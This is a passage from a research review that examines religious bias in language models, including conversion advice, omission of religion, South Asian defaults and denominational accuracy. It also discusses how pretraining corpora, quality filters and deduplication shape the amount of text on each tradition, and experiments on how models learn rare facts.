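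Sunni and Shia Islam, Hinduism, Judaism and Buddhism were all close to balance on average. However, the models disagreed sharply on Buddhism. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Max disfavoured it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it. The averages for Sunni and Shia Islam could hide similar disagreement, so they don't show that any particular model treats either group evenly. On nine of the 14 groups, the models did not agree enough for the team to report a general trend.

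This ranking does not seem to follow the amount of text about each group. Sikhs and Bahá'ís are small minorities in the English-speaking world, and atheism is a common subject of online argument. Jehovah's Witnesses publish a great deal online, so a shortage of text probably does not explain their low score. The content of the text could still matter, since a model may have been trained on many critical accounts by former members.

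Some of the advice may also be reasonable. When a Protestant asked about joining the Witnesses, GPT-5.4 mentioned shunning and the limited room for dissent, and the judge scored the reply 2. The Witnesses do shun people who are expelled, and an adviser who left that out would not be helping the user. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call the asymmetries bias because of real features like these. Researchers could test whether a model is responding to such features by describing a group's practices without naming it, then adding the name and checking whether the score changes.

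The scores seem broadly sound. Six people rated 28 of the replies, and the intraclass correlation between their consensus and the judge's scores was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the sample contained four replies at each point of the seven-point scale, and replies at opposite ends are easy to tell apart. Most of the 3,640 replies were less extreme, and agreement on those may well be lower. The raters also came from the research group and had the subject of bias in mind.

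The judge scored Gemini's replies about 0.8 points more encouraging than human raters did. According to the published explanation, the judge instead marked Gemini down for suggesting that users blend two faiths. The examples support the first statement. For a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í faith, the judge gave 7 and the human raters averaged 5.7. This error would cancel out in J − L if it were constant, but not if it depended on how easily two faiths blend.

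In a smaller trial with three models and four groups, the team reworded the question to vary how certain the user was, how attached they were to their old faith, and whether their family was supportive. The scores shifted somewhat, but the groups kept roughly the same positions relative to one another.

### What the differences between models show

Israelsen and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide up the variation in the scores.

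| Source of variation | Share | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 30.2% | Preferences that the models have in common (17.9% for the faith joined, 12.3% for the faith left) |
| Model | 14.8% | Some models are more encouraging than others, whatever the faiths |
| Interaction of model and religion | 21.1% | Preferences peculiar to a model |
| Residual | 34.0% | Effects of particular pairs of faiths, and chance |

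The team's case for the influence of post-training rests on the model and interaction shares added together, about 36%.

The 14.8% shouldn't really be part of that argument. It reflects that Anthropic's models tend to discourage people from changing religion at all, while the others tend to encourage it. That difference in general caution could easily come from post-training, but only the 21.1% reflects which religions a model prefers.

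The 21.1% cannot be attributed to one stage of training, because the companies' corpora also differ. Overlapping web text would produce the larger shared component, but so would similar post-training at different companies or accurate knowledge of what the religions are like, so that component does not show that pretraining is responsible.

Comparing models from the same company would be more informative. Grok 4.20 was a clear outlier in how unevenly it treated joining and leaving, and the study also included Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3. If all three learned from much the same corpus, a later training stage probably caused Grok 4.20's unevenness. But xAI doesn't publish its corpora, so this explanation is tentative.

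Some differences may also come from the voice a model adopts. When an agnostic felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 replied as if it were a member ("we believe in continuing revelation") and scored 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended talking to both devoted and former members, and scored 3. DeepSeek's answer looks more like an imitation of a missionary than a considered preference for the Latter-day Saints. If it imitated believers of every faith a user wanted to join, its replies would be very encouraging, but its J − L scores could still be near zero.

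### How often models leave religion out

In the companion study, Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models 150 everyday questions on topics such as grief, marriage and honesty. On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of their answers, or about 13 of 150.

In the survey of what people expect, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average was about 3, or "maybe", so the public seems to have regarded religion as a possible but not necessary part of the answer. The survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people rather than one with a chatbot. It also introduced the items as "ethical, moral or religious questions", which may have prompted respondents to think of religion.

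The choice of questions also widens the gap. The team selected questions that religion would naturally bear on, rated 343 of them, and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people and models. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to expose a problem, but it means the 8.4% doesn't estimate how often models mention religion in ordinary advice. Across all 343 questions, human expectations and the models' behaviour had a weak positive correlation of 0.26.

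The scoring was also stricter in places than the rubric suggests. One of the paper's two example answers, from GPT-5.4 to a user who regrets a year of mistakes, suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor" among others. The rubric gives credit for any mention of a religious leader, so this answer arguably deserved credit, but it got none. The paper's abstract also contradicts its results section. The abstract says that models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for practical ones such as grief, but the results section reports higher scores for grief than for meaning and purpose.

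Since a mention of any faith earned full credit, the study can't show whether models omit some religions more than others. It does bear on whether omission comes from a lack of text, particularly beside *When Personalization Becomes Bias*. That team simulated 432 conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok gave financial advice, and the prompts stated the religion of both adviser and client. Only 12–18% of the replies counted as unbiased, and when the two shared a faith, explicit religious language almost always appeared. The models tested there evidently had plenty to say about religion once the prompt raised it. (The two teams also treat opposite behaviour as bias, one objecting when religion is missing and the other when it intrudes.)

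Training data could still influence how readily a model brings up religion unprompted. Wingate and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 mentioned religion unusually often. They suggest that it may have learned this from posts on X, where religion is a common topic, but they also consider that it may be less cautious than other models. They did not test either explanation.

Both studies come from institutions with religious commitments. Brigham Young University belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund and write both papers, publishes material about that church. The wider consortium behind the work includes Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the 150 omission questions, compared with 15 from all other faith contributors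 combined. None of this invalidates the results, but a consortium that wants AI to represent religion well has some stake in finding that AI represents it badly, and replication by a team without such ties would help.

### Hindu and Muslim defaults

Studies from South Asia show how much a model's default religion depends on the setting. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They used half of the stories to study caste and coded the other half by religion. Compared with the census, the stories overrepresented Hindus in every state and for every kind of ritual. Muslims make up 14% of India's population but hardly appeared. Asking for "another" or "a different" story often changed the castes but had little effect on religion, except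 in Odisha, where it added tribal rituals but not Islamic ones.

Seth and colleagues argue that scarce data can't fully explain the uneven treatment, because Wikipedia and similar sources have substantial material on Indian Muslims. They propose a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a group with even a small majority in the training text dominates the output. They did not examine a corpus, and OpenAI has not published the one it used for training.

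Their argument needs another step. They ran the model on its default settings, under which it samples each token according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. A model that had learned the proportions in its text would then roughly reproduce them. If a tenth of the comparable wedding stories in the corpus were Muslim, about a tenth of the model's stories should be too. So either the text most like these prompts was almost entirely Hindu, whatever the corpus held elsewhere, or a later stage of training raised the Hindu share from a majority to nearly all of the stories, and we can't determine which from the stories alone.

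In Bangla, the bias is in the opposite direction. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models chose the right words for relatives, some of which differ between Hindu and Muslim families. The prompts told the models to follow Bangladeshi practice and either stated the family's religion, hinted at it with a name, or left it out. Errors were significantly lopsided for 11 of the models, mostly because they used Muslim terms in Hindu settings. Each model made only 24 to 65 such errors. With 24 errors, a split of 17 to 7 is enough for significance, so a substantial share may still have gone the other way.

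Sijan and colleagues hypothesise that minority usage is underrepresented in the training data. That is plausible, but Bangla is also the main language of West Bengal, a mostly Hindu state in India, so Hindu text in Bangla may not be scarce. The instruction to follow practice in Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim, could itself have led the models to use Muslim terms. The errors on families explicitly identified as Hindu are more informative, because a default seems to override the question, as it would if a model gave the Hanafi ruling to someone who had asked for the Maliki one.

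Language models don't treat Islam and Hinduism in a consistent way. *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) illustrates how older models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 linked Islam with violence, and *When Personalization Becomes Bias* cites work by Sadhu and colleagues in which models often framed Islam negatively and Hinduism positively. But *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) reports higher bias scores for Hindu identities than for Muslim ones in Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi and Bangla. Those scores come from a list of words tied to South Asian stereotypes, and a major reason for the result was that models associated Hindu women with domestic life. These findings need not conflict, because a model can stereotype a religion's gender roles without associating that religion with violence.

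*FairI Tales* (2025) compared more Indian groups and found that models tended to judge the major religions and sects negatively, and smaller groups such as Buddhists, Jains and Sufis positively. If the major religions also have the most pretraining text, which seems likely, this is another case in which more text did not lead to more favorable treatment.

### Guessing a person's religion

A model's default religion can also change completely with the wording of the prompt. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to invent profiles of people, including their religion. The prompts either gave a name associated with a group or stated the group outright. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

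| Group | When given a name | When told the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80% Jewish, 4% Christian | 100% Christian |
| Black | 46% Muslim, 30% Christian | 100% Christian |
| Asian | 36% Christian, 20% Buddhist | 98% Buddhist |

The same model described 80% of white people as Jewish in one condition and none in the other. Its training corpus was the same in both, so the total amount of text on Judaism can't explain the difference. The results depend on which associations the prompt calls up, and the particular names probably had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues used 500 male names to study gender, the model described none of those people as Jewish.

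GPT-4o-mini also turned moderate tendencies in the stated groups into total or near-total ones. It made every millennial unaffiliated and every baby boomer Christian, while the effect sizes in the paper imply that the real American figures used for comparison were about 35% and 79%. It also made 98% of Asian Americans Buddhist. The effect sizes imply comparison figures of 1% Buddhist and 6% Jewish for this group, which look like two swapped columns, but 98% is far too high either way. The invented funeral-prayer example shows the same kind of exaggeration.

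### Tests within Christianity

The conversion study shows that models can treat denominations of one religion very differently, since Catholics and Jehovah's Witnesses were at opposite ends of its results. It provides little evidence about whether models know one denomination's teaching better than another's.

For *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) of Fide AI wrote 120 scenarios to test Christian guidance, 35 of them on matters that divide churches, such as baptism, the Eucharist and ordination. An answer on these matters can score at most 74 out of 100 if it misrepresents a named tradition. Chao notes that models often answer a Catholic question as if the user were broadly evangelical, or an Orthodox one from a Protestant point of view. This is the Christian counterpart of defaulting to one school of law.

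The design is Protestant, as Chao acknowledges. It classes the sacraments and church government as secondary doctrine, whereas Catholic and Orthodox churches regard them as part of what the Church is. The marking instructions are meant to compensate for this. For instance, an answer to a Catholic loses marks if it presents defined dogma as private opinion.

Without special instructions, 14 models averaged 88.7 on the 35 scenarios. Answering from the wrong tradition was not among the most frequent failures overall. But Chao does not report scores by denomination, so the average could hide a model that did very well on Baptist questions and badly on Orthodox ones.

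General instructions, such as to cite sources carefully and respect the user's choices, raised the average score on these scenarios to 91.4. The instructions included no denomination's doctrine, so missing knowledge did not cause all of the lost marks. But they also described much of the behaviour that the test rewards, which would raise scores even if the models understood each tradition no better.

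Three model judges did the marking. To check them, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist, a Catholic, an Eastern Orthodox Christian, a Presbyterian and a member of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. On average, this simulated panel marked about 9 points lower than the judges. Chao treats the panel as a preliminary check, not a substitute for human reviewers. The panel would be especially unreliable for finding an accuracy gap between denominations. If GPT-5.4 had learned less about Orthodoxy than about Baptist teaching, its simulated Orthodox reviewer would tend to miss the errors that make up the gap.

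Chao's test is the closest to a comparison of accuracy across Christian denominations, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison for Jewish movements, Buddhist schools or Hindu traditions. FiqhQA's format could be adapted fairly easily, for example to ask who may receive baptism in the Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and Baptist churches.

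## How much text on each tradition the corpora hold

Nobody appears to have published a count of pretraining text by Islamic school or Christian denomination. Researchers have published coarser measures, such as the share of a corpus that concerns religion and the size of the largest religious websites. These figures make a large imbalance between religions likely but give almost no information about the balance between, for example, Hanafi and Maliki law.

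### Lists of websites

One method is to add up a corpus's text by website and see who runs the largest sites. Schaul, Chen and Tiku of the Washington Post did this in April 2023 for C4, a corpus of about 160 billion tokens that Google built from a 2019 web crawl. Fourteen of the 20 largest religious sites were Christian and two were Jewish. Muslims, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses had one each, and the remaining site covered all religions.

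C4 is now mainly of historical interest, since Olmo 3 trained on about 37 times as much text. The ranking also counts sites, so 14 Christian sites to one Muslim site does not mean 14 times as much text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, and found 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. Most parish blogs and mosque websites are presumably in the second group, so a list of top sites misses them, along with religious text on Wikipedia, in newspapers and on general discussion forums.

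Web traffic is a poor measure of how much text a corpus holds on each tradition, because a crawler collects a page once per crawl however many people read it. According to Exploding Topics, a web analytics service, the most visited religious site in December 2025 was Bible Gateway, with 75.3 million visits a month, followed by the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, jw.org. No Muslim, Jewish, Hindu or Buddhist site made the top ten. But an English Bible has fewer than 800,000 words, and millions of people return to the same pages.

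### Topic classifiers

Wettig and colleagues used a more systematic method. They had a large language model assign web pages to 24 topics, trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels, and ran the classifier on all 200 billion tokens. Religion, including spirituality, made up 4.8% of the text (roughly 9.6 billion tokens), slightly more than science and technology at 4.1%. The Olmo 3 team later used the same topics.

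The 4.8% is approximate because each page gets only the topic that seems most prominent. A page on Islamic inheritance might count as law, and a page on a medieval monastery as history. The classifier was fairly accurate, agreeing with the large model on 93.5% of the pages where the large model was confident, and on at least 87% of such pages within every topic. The main limitation is that the scheme has a single category for all religions.

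A finer set of labels already exists in *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in which a small model gave each of 23.6 billion pages a library-style subject code. Codes that begin with 2 are for religion, and two further digits narrow the subject. The codes should match those of the Dewey Decimal system, in which 282 is the Catholic Church, 286 covers Baptists, 296 is Judaism and 297 is Islam. The labels for every page are public, according to Essential AI's *Essential-Web* page, so anyone with enough storage could produce a rough count by religion and for some denominations. Hojel and colleagues used the codes to extract text on mathematics, software, medicine and science.

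Such a count would need checking, because the third digit is the least reliable one. Hojel and colleagues compared the labels with those of two stronger language models using a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a random sample, agreement between labellers (kappa) was 0.88 for the first digit of the code, 0.81 for the second and 0.63 for the third, which separates Islam from Judaism. Even the 0.63 is based on a lenient measure, since each labeller could give two codes and any overlap counted as agreement.

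The codes would also be of little use for comparing Islamic schools. All the schools share the code for Islam, and Dewey places much of Islamic law under law. A query for class 2 could find plenty of sermons and Qur'an commentaries but miss the fiqh manuals that matter most for FiqhQA.

### Languages with little text

In many smaller languages, religious translation supplies much of the text on the web. Penedo and colleagues, who released the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 in 2025, noted that Bible and Wikipedia pages dominate many of its smallest languages. Jehovah's Witnesses also translate on an unusual scale, and in 2019 Agić and Vulić used Witness publications in more than 300 languages to build a translation dataset, JW300.

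A language's corpus can therefore be overwhelmingly Christian even if most of its speakers are not. This probably has little direct effect on answers in English, because these languages contribute few tokens to the total. It could matter a great deal to someone who asks a religious question in one of them, though the effect may also depend on how much the model carries over from larger languages.

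### Where the imbalance comes from

The choice of language also affects larger traditions. After removing duplicates, Hojel and colleagues kept only English pages, which cut the collection from 70.5 billion to 34.8 billion. For Islamic law, an English filter probably favours the Hanafi school over the Maliki. Pakistan is mostly Hanafi and uses English widely in education and government, and scholars of South Asian background run English fatwa sites in Britain and South Africa. Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which are Maliki, publish mostly in Arabic and French. But the filter also removes Hanafi text in Turkish and Urdu, and Shafi'i text in Indonesian.

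Books are another source of text. The best available evidence on digitised law books comes from *IslamicLegalBench*, for which Elmahjub and colleagues surveyed 60 works and selected 38.

| School | Books | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 10 | 26% |
| Maliki | 8 | 21% |
| Hanbali | 6 | 16% |
| Shafi'i | 5 | 13% |
| Twelver | 4 | 11% |
| Zaydi | 3 | 8% |
| Zahiri | 2 | 5% |

A table in the paper lists nine Hanafi books, but with that figure its entries add up to only 37. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that the distribution partly reflects what publishers and libraries have digitised. The larger Sunni schools have more machine-readable works, while Shia and Zahiri works are harder to find in that form. A corpus therefore plausibly holds less Zaydi law than Hanafi law.

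The shares still don't measure the makeup of a corpus, or even of the stock of digitised books. Elmahjub and colleagues guaranteed every school a minimum number of works, which raises the shares of the small schools. They also preferred texts that are scarce online, which distorts the shares too. If a school's classics are on hundreds of websites, this preference could exclude the books that contribute most to its training text. They also excluded works devoted only to ritual, though most people's questions about fiqh probably concern prayer, fasting and washing.

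Counting books also ignores their length. The Hanafi list counts al-Quduri's short manual and al-Sarakhsi's *al-Mabsut*, which fills about 30 printed volumes, as one book each. Most of these works are in Arabic, so an English-only corpus would contain them only in translation, if at all. For these reasons, the count of ten Hanafi books to eight Maliki ones is no evidence that GPT-4o's corpus held about 1.25 times as much Hanafi text as Maliki text.

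Fatwa sites can easily contribute more text to a corpus than books do. Elmahjub and colleagues mention a set of questions on inheritance law that other researchers derived from 32,000 fatwas on a single site, Islamweb. If each fatwa had 300 words (an invented figure), these would come to 9.6 million words, as much as 32 manuals of 300,000 words each. Fatwas are also repetitive. Thousands of people ask whether something breaks the fast, and each answer restates, in slightly different words, the same school's rule that a classical manual states once.

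IslamQA.org, the site Atif and colleagues had in mind when they speculated about Hanafi text, collects answers from many other fatwa sites and sorts them by school. It has sections for all four Sunni schools, but most of its answers are Hanafi. The similarly named islamqa.info publishes its own answers in many languages. These often compare the views of several schools and then recommend the one the site considers best supported by the evidence, which is frequently the Hanbali view. Anyone who searches a corpus for "islamqa" and counts every result as Hanafi will therefore overcount Hanafi text. Because IslamQA.org republishes other sites' answers, many of its pages may also duplicate text elsewhere in the crawl.

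Governments can reduce the supply of text too. *RUSSIA*, a report by the religious-freedom news service Forum 18, describes how the Russian authorities blocked sites that carry the literature of the Jehovah's Witnesses or of Said Nursi, a Muslim theologian from Turkey. Some owners then deleted their sites or stopped paying for them, and gambling, dating or pornography sites took over several of the addresses. A corpus may still contain some of the blocked text, because jw.org is available outside Russia and older crawls may preserve pages from sites that have since disappeared. But if a small community has only a few websites, losing one could remove most of its recent text in the site's language.

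### What filtering and deduplication change

A crawl differs greatly from the corpus developers make from it. Hojel and colleagues began with 248.4 billion pages from 101 crawls and kept 9.5% of them. Deduplication alone removed 71.6% of the original pages, and this step should affect republished fatwas more than most text.

They removed exact copies first and then looked for near-copies. To compare two pages, their method breaks each into short sequences of words and estimates the similarity s, the number of sequences the pages share divided by the number that occur in either. With their settings, the method detects a pair of pages with probability

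1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴

A fatwa that appears on a second site under a slightly different heading might have a similarity of 0.9, and the method would detect it 99.9% of the time. If someone pastes the fatwa into a page twice as long, the similarity falls to about 0.5 and the chance of detection to 3%. Reworded answers to the same question would nearly always stay in the corpus. So IslamQA.org's republished answers may add much less to a corpus than the size of the site suggests, while a site that writes 50 new answers to the same question could have all 50 included.

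Hojel and colleagues searched for near-copies only within each crawl. Across crawls, they removed pages only if the text was identical. A fatwa page with a list of recent questions that changes every week could therefore appear in the corpus many times, in principle once for each of the 101 crawls, while a static scan of a law book would appear once.

The next filters remove pages that look like poor text. One rule rejects pages with fewer than 50 words, which would remove the shortest fatwas. Another rejects most pages with more than ten words from a public list of obscene terms. That list includes ordinary anatomical words, which jurists need in chapters on ritual washing and marriage. Because the limit is the same for pages of any length, a complete manual of fiqh would exceed it much more easily than a single fatwa would. Nobody seems to have checked how much religious law this rule removes,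 but it could plausibly favour fatwas over manuals.

Researchers have measured such side effects for other groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, identified people named in samples of Common Crawl and applied seven filters to the sentences that mentioned them. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A quality filter that selects text resembling pages linked from Reddit removed 33% for Western women and 45% for Western men, which raised the number of mentions of women relative to men by about a fifth. The study did not cover religion, but a similar one could, because its list of people comes from Wikidata, which records the religion of many of them.

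The amount of text on religion as a whole depends heavily on the quality filter, as Wettig and colleagues show. They tested two filters that each kept 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

| Version of the corpus | Share on religion | Approximate tokens on religion |
|---|---|---|
| Before quality filtering | 4.8% | 9.6 billion |
| After FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational text | 8.1% | 2.4 billion |
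| After DCLM-fasttext, which selects text resembling chatbot answers and plain-language explanations | 5.7% | 1.7 billion |

Both filters raised religion's share, even though they discarded most of the religious text. Wettig and colleagues also calculated a mixture of topics that should improve scores on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. This mixture reduced religion to 3.2%, or slightly under 1 billion tokens in a corpus of this size. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore end up with amounts of religious text that differ by a factor of 2.5, without either deciding anything about religion.

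The same filters could change the balance between traditions, because they keep some kinds of page at higher rates than others. FineWeb-Edu multiplied the share of encyclopedia-style articles by 4.2 and that of question-and-answer forums by 1.5, while DCLM-fasttext multiplied those shares by 1.9 and 3.2. DCLM-fasttext also doubled the share of transcripts, which would include sermons, while FineWeb-Edu reduced it by about a third.

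Suppose that two schools start with equal amounts of text. Four-fifths of school A's text is questions and answers and the rest is encyclopedia-style articles, while school B has the reverse. Applying the measured multipliers to these invented proportions gives school A 36% more text than school B after DCLM-fasttext, and school B 79% more than school A after FineWeb-Edu. The example assumes that the filters affect religious pages as they do other pages of the same format, which nobody has tested. If that is roughly right, we can't tell from the original crawl which school has more text in the finished corpus.

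Olmo 3's quality filter was trained on examples similar to those used for DCLM-fasttext, so it may behave more like that filter and favour fatwa sites. Outsiders can't make this guess for most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now usually don't release their filtering code or its results.

### How to count the text of a school

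Researchers could still directly count the text on each tradition in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. The count would apply to models trained on that corpus but would be only suggestive for GPT-4o.

Search terms are hard to choose because names vary in spelling and can have several meanings. English writers spell Shafi'i in at least six ways. "Maliki" is also the surname of Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister of Iraq from 2006 to 2014, so a simple search would find thousands of news reports unrelated to Maliki law. Christian terms are ambiguous too. "Baptist" matches John the Baptist and many American hospitals, and "Orthodox" matches Orthodox Jews and orthodox economics.

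Searching for school names also finds text about a school more readily than text written within it. An encyclopedia article on the Maliki school uses the name constantly, but a Maliki jurist writing for Maliki students may just give the ruling, or cite Khalil's *Mukhtasar* and assume that readers know which school it belongs to. So the search should also use the titles of standard works, the names of jurists, and a list of websites with known affiliations. The 38 books in *IslamicLegalBench* would be a good start. The two kinds of text should then be counted separately, since an article on the history of Maliki scholarship in Timbuktu may contain no rulings.

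The next step is to check a sample by hand. If M is the number of tokens on the pages that match, p the share of those tokens that really concern the school, and r the share of all relevant text that the search found, the estimated total is

T = M × p / r

To estimate p, a reader who knows the law can judge passages drawn at random from the matching text. Longer documents should have a proportionally higher chance of selection, because a 500-page manual contributes more text than a forum paragraph. Estimating r is harder because it requires assembling a separate collection of documents from the school without using the search terms, then checking how many the search would find.

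In the following example, all the numbers are invented. The amounts are in millions of tokens.

| Step | Hanafi | Maliki | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on pages that match the search terms | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Relevant text, if 90% and 40% pass the hand check | 54 | 20 | 2.7 |
| Estimated total, if the search found 60% and 50% of relevant text | 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Text written within the school, if this is 80% and 60% of the total | 72 | 24 | 3.0 |
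| Distinct text, if half and one-sixth of this consists of copies | 36 | 20 | 1.8 |

The schools look nearly level in the raw search, but the later steps give the Hanafi school a lead of 1.8 to 3 times. The hand check changes the ratio most, because many of the Maliki matches in this example are about the politician. It also adds uncertainty, because a result of 40% from 200 Maliki passages has a margin of about 7 points either way. The estimate of 20 million tokens of relevant text could therefore be as low as 17 million or as high as 23 million.

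Whether to use the last row or the one above it depends on the question. A model trains on every copy that remains in the corpus, so a count of its exposure should include those copies and count each page as many times as the developers repeat it. A count without duplicates better shows how much of the law the corpus covers, because a thousand copies of one fatwa on fasting contain no information about divorce. A careful report would include both figures.

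For explaining a specific accuracy gap, counting the text on each test question would be better still. For FiqhQA, this means searching for passages that state each school's ruling on each of its 120 questions. A corpus might contain three times as much Hanafi text as text from another school, yet have equally clear statements of both schools' rulings on the funeral prayer. If the Hanafi lead in accuracy appeared only on questions where the corpus has more Hanafi statements, the data explanation would be much more convincing.

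### Why volume does not predict attitude

Such a count would be much less useful for explaining attitude gaps. The Jehovah's Witnesses scored low in the conversion study, even though the C4 ranking and JW300 make a shortage of Witness text unlikely.

Critical text can outweigh a larger volume of favourable text if it is closer to what the user asks. Suppose that 80% of the text on a religion comes from its own publications and 20% from hostile former members. If favourable text counts as +1 and hostile text as −1, the average is +0.6. But former members often discuss whether people should join, while the official publications may rarely discuss it in those terms. If 70% of the text most similar to a user's question about joining is hostile, the average for that text is −0.4. In this invented example, a model could learn mostly favourable material about the religion and still advise people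 against joining it.

Quality filters may widen the difference. DCLM-fasttext cut the share of organisations' news and "about us" pages to about a fifth of its original level and raised the share of comment sections by half. A religion's official announcements could therefore largely disappear while arguments about it remain. However, much of jw.org is magazine articles and Bible study material, which a filter might well keep.

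Researchers who count passages to explain attitudes would have to record who wrote each one, whether it is favourable, and whether it concerns joining the tradition, leaving it or something else. They would also need to check whether any criticism is accurate.

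## Theory and controlled training experiments on unequal data

Unequal text could lead to unequal answers in two ways. The first is scarcity, where a ruling appears too rarely in the training text for a model to learn it, so the model gets it wrong even when the question names the school. The second is prevalence, where the question names no school and the model gives the most common answer in its training text, even if it has learned every school's position. Researchers have tested both by training models on altered text, though apparently never with religious text.

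### How each mechanism would change an answer

For a question that names no school, the probability of a ruling is the sum over the schools of P(school | question) × P(ruling | school, question). Prevalence affects the first factor, the weight each school gets, and scarcity affects the second. The weights may differ from the schools' shares of the whole corpus because they probably depend most on text that resembles the question. For example, a layperson's question about an uncle's funeral looks more like a page on a fatwa site than a page of a legal manual.

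Suppose that a model knows all four schools' rulings on the funeral prayer for an absent person, and weights the schools 50% Hanafi, 10% Maliki, 25% Shafi'i and 15% Hanbali. (These shares are invented.) "Not prescribed", the Hanafi and Maliki ruling, gets 60%, and "prescribed" gets 40%. What users see also depends on the temperature T, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks an answer. It changes each probability p to

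p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they are squared and rescaled, so "not prescribed" gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the figure is 100%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that this maximises accuracy when a question has one correct answer. On the funeral prayer, it means that no user sees the view held by two schools.

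This calculation assumes that the model samples a ruling directly. If it first samples a school and then outputs that school's ruling, the temperature applies to the four school weights instead, and "not prescribed" gets 75% at T = 0.5. Sampling the school first can even reverse the answer. With weights of 40% Hanafi, 5% Maliki, 30% Shafi'i and 25% Hanbali, the most likely ruling is "prescribed" (55%), but the most likely school is the Hanafi, whose ruling is "not prescribed".

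Scarcity and prevalence predict different results on the two kinds of test.

| Mechanism | Question names the school | Question names no school | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity alone | Lower accuracy for the school with less text | Little preference between schools, but more wrong or vague answers when the model attempts the rarer school's ruling | More text on that school, or a larger model |
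| Prevalence alone | Equal accuracy | Mostly the commonest ruling | Naming the school in the question |

Multiple-choice tests make it hard to distinguish prevalence from scarcity, because a model that has learned only Hanafi law may pick the Hanafi option just because it recognises it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model's default perspective from its ability to take another when asked, and notes that neither implies the other. A model that leans Hanafi by default without being more accurate on Hanafi law, as Fanar seemed to, would fit prevalence better than scarcity.

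### Early work on rare facts

Much of the argument that scarce training data limits what models learn comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

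To test whether relevant documents improve a model's answers, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the C4 corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because both did badly. Removing more Maliki text would therefore not much lower the score of a model that already fails most Maliki questions.

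In their data, when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. By analogy, thousands of pages that mention the Maliki school may not help a model learn its ruling on the funeral prayer if almost none of them state it. Questions ranked similarly by count across five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If the same is true of fiqh, counts from an open corpus would be a fairly good guide to those in an undisclosed one. But trivia about famous people appears all over the web, while coverage of fiqh may depend more on which sites and books a developer includes.

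The most pessimistic estimate comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times BLOOM's size, to match people on rare questions. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example.) Later experiments suggest that this is too high, because the number of times a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it falls much faster as models grow. Even so, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, reports that larger models perform better on average but still fail persistently on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge.

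### How often a model must see a fact

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that learning can start abruptly. They invented hundreds of thousands of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies into web text. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures.

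A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, recall rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, recall stayed near zero even after the smaller model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times.

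Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training reduces the total error over all text, so it pays to spend capacity wherever each unit reduces the error most. A rare fact contributes little to the total, and the model does better by improving its predictions of ordinary web text until the fact's frequency passes a threshold. In their theory, the threshold frequency f depends on model size M as

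f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

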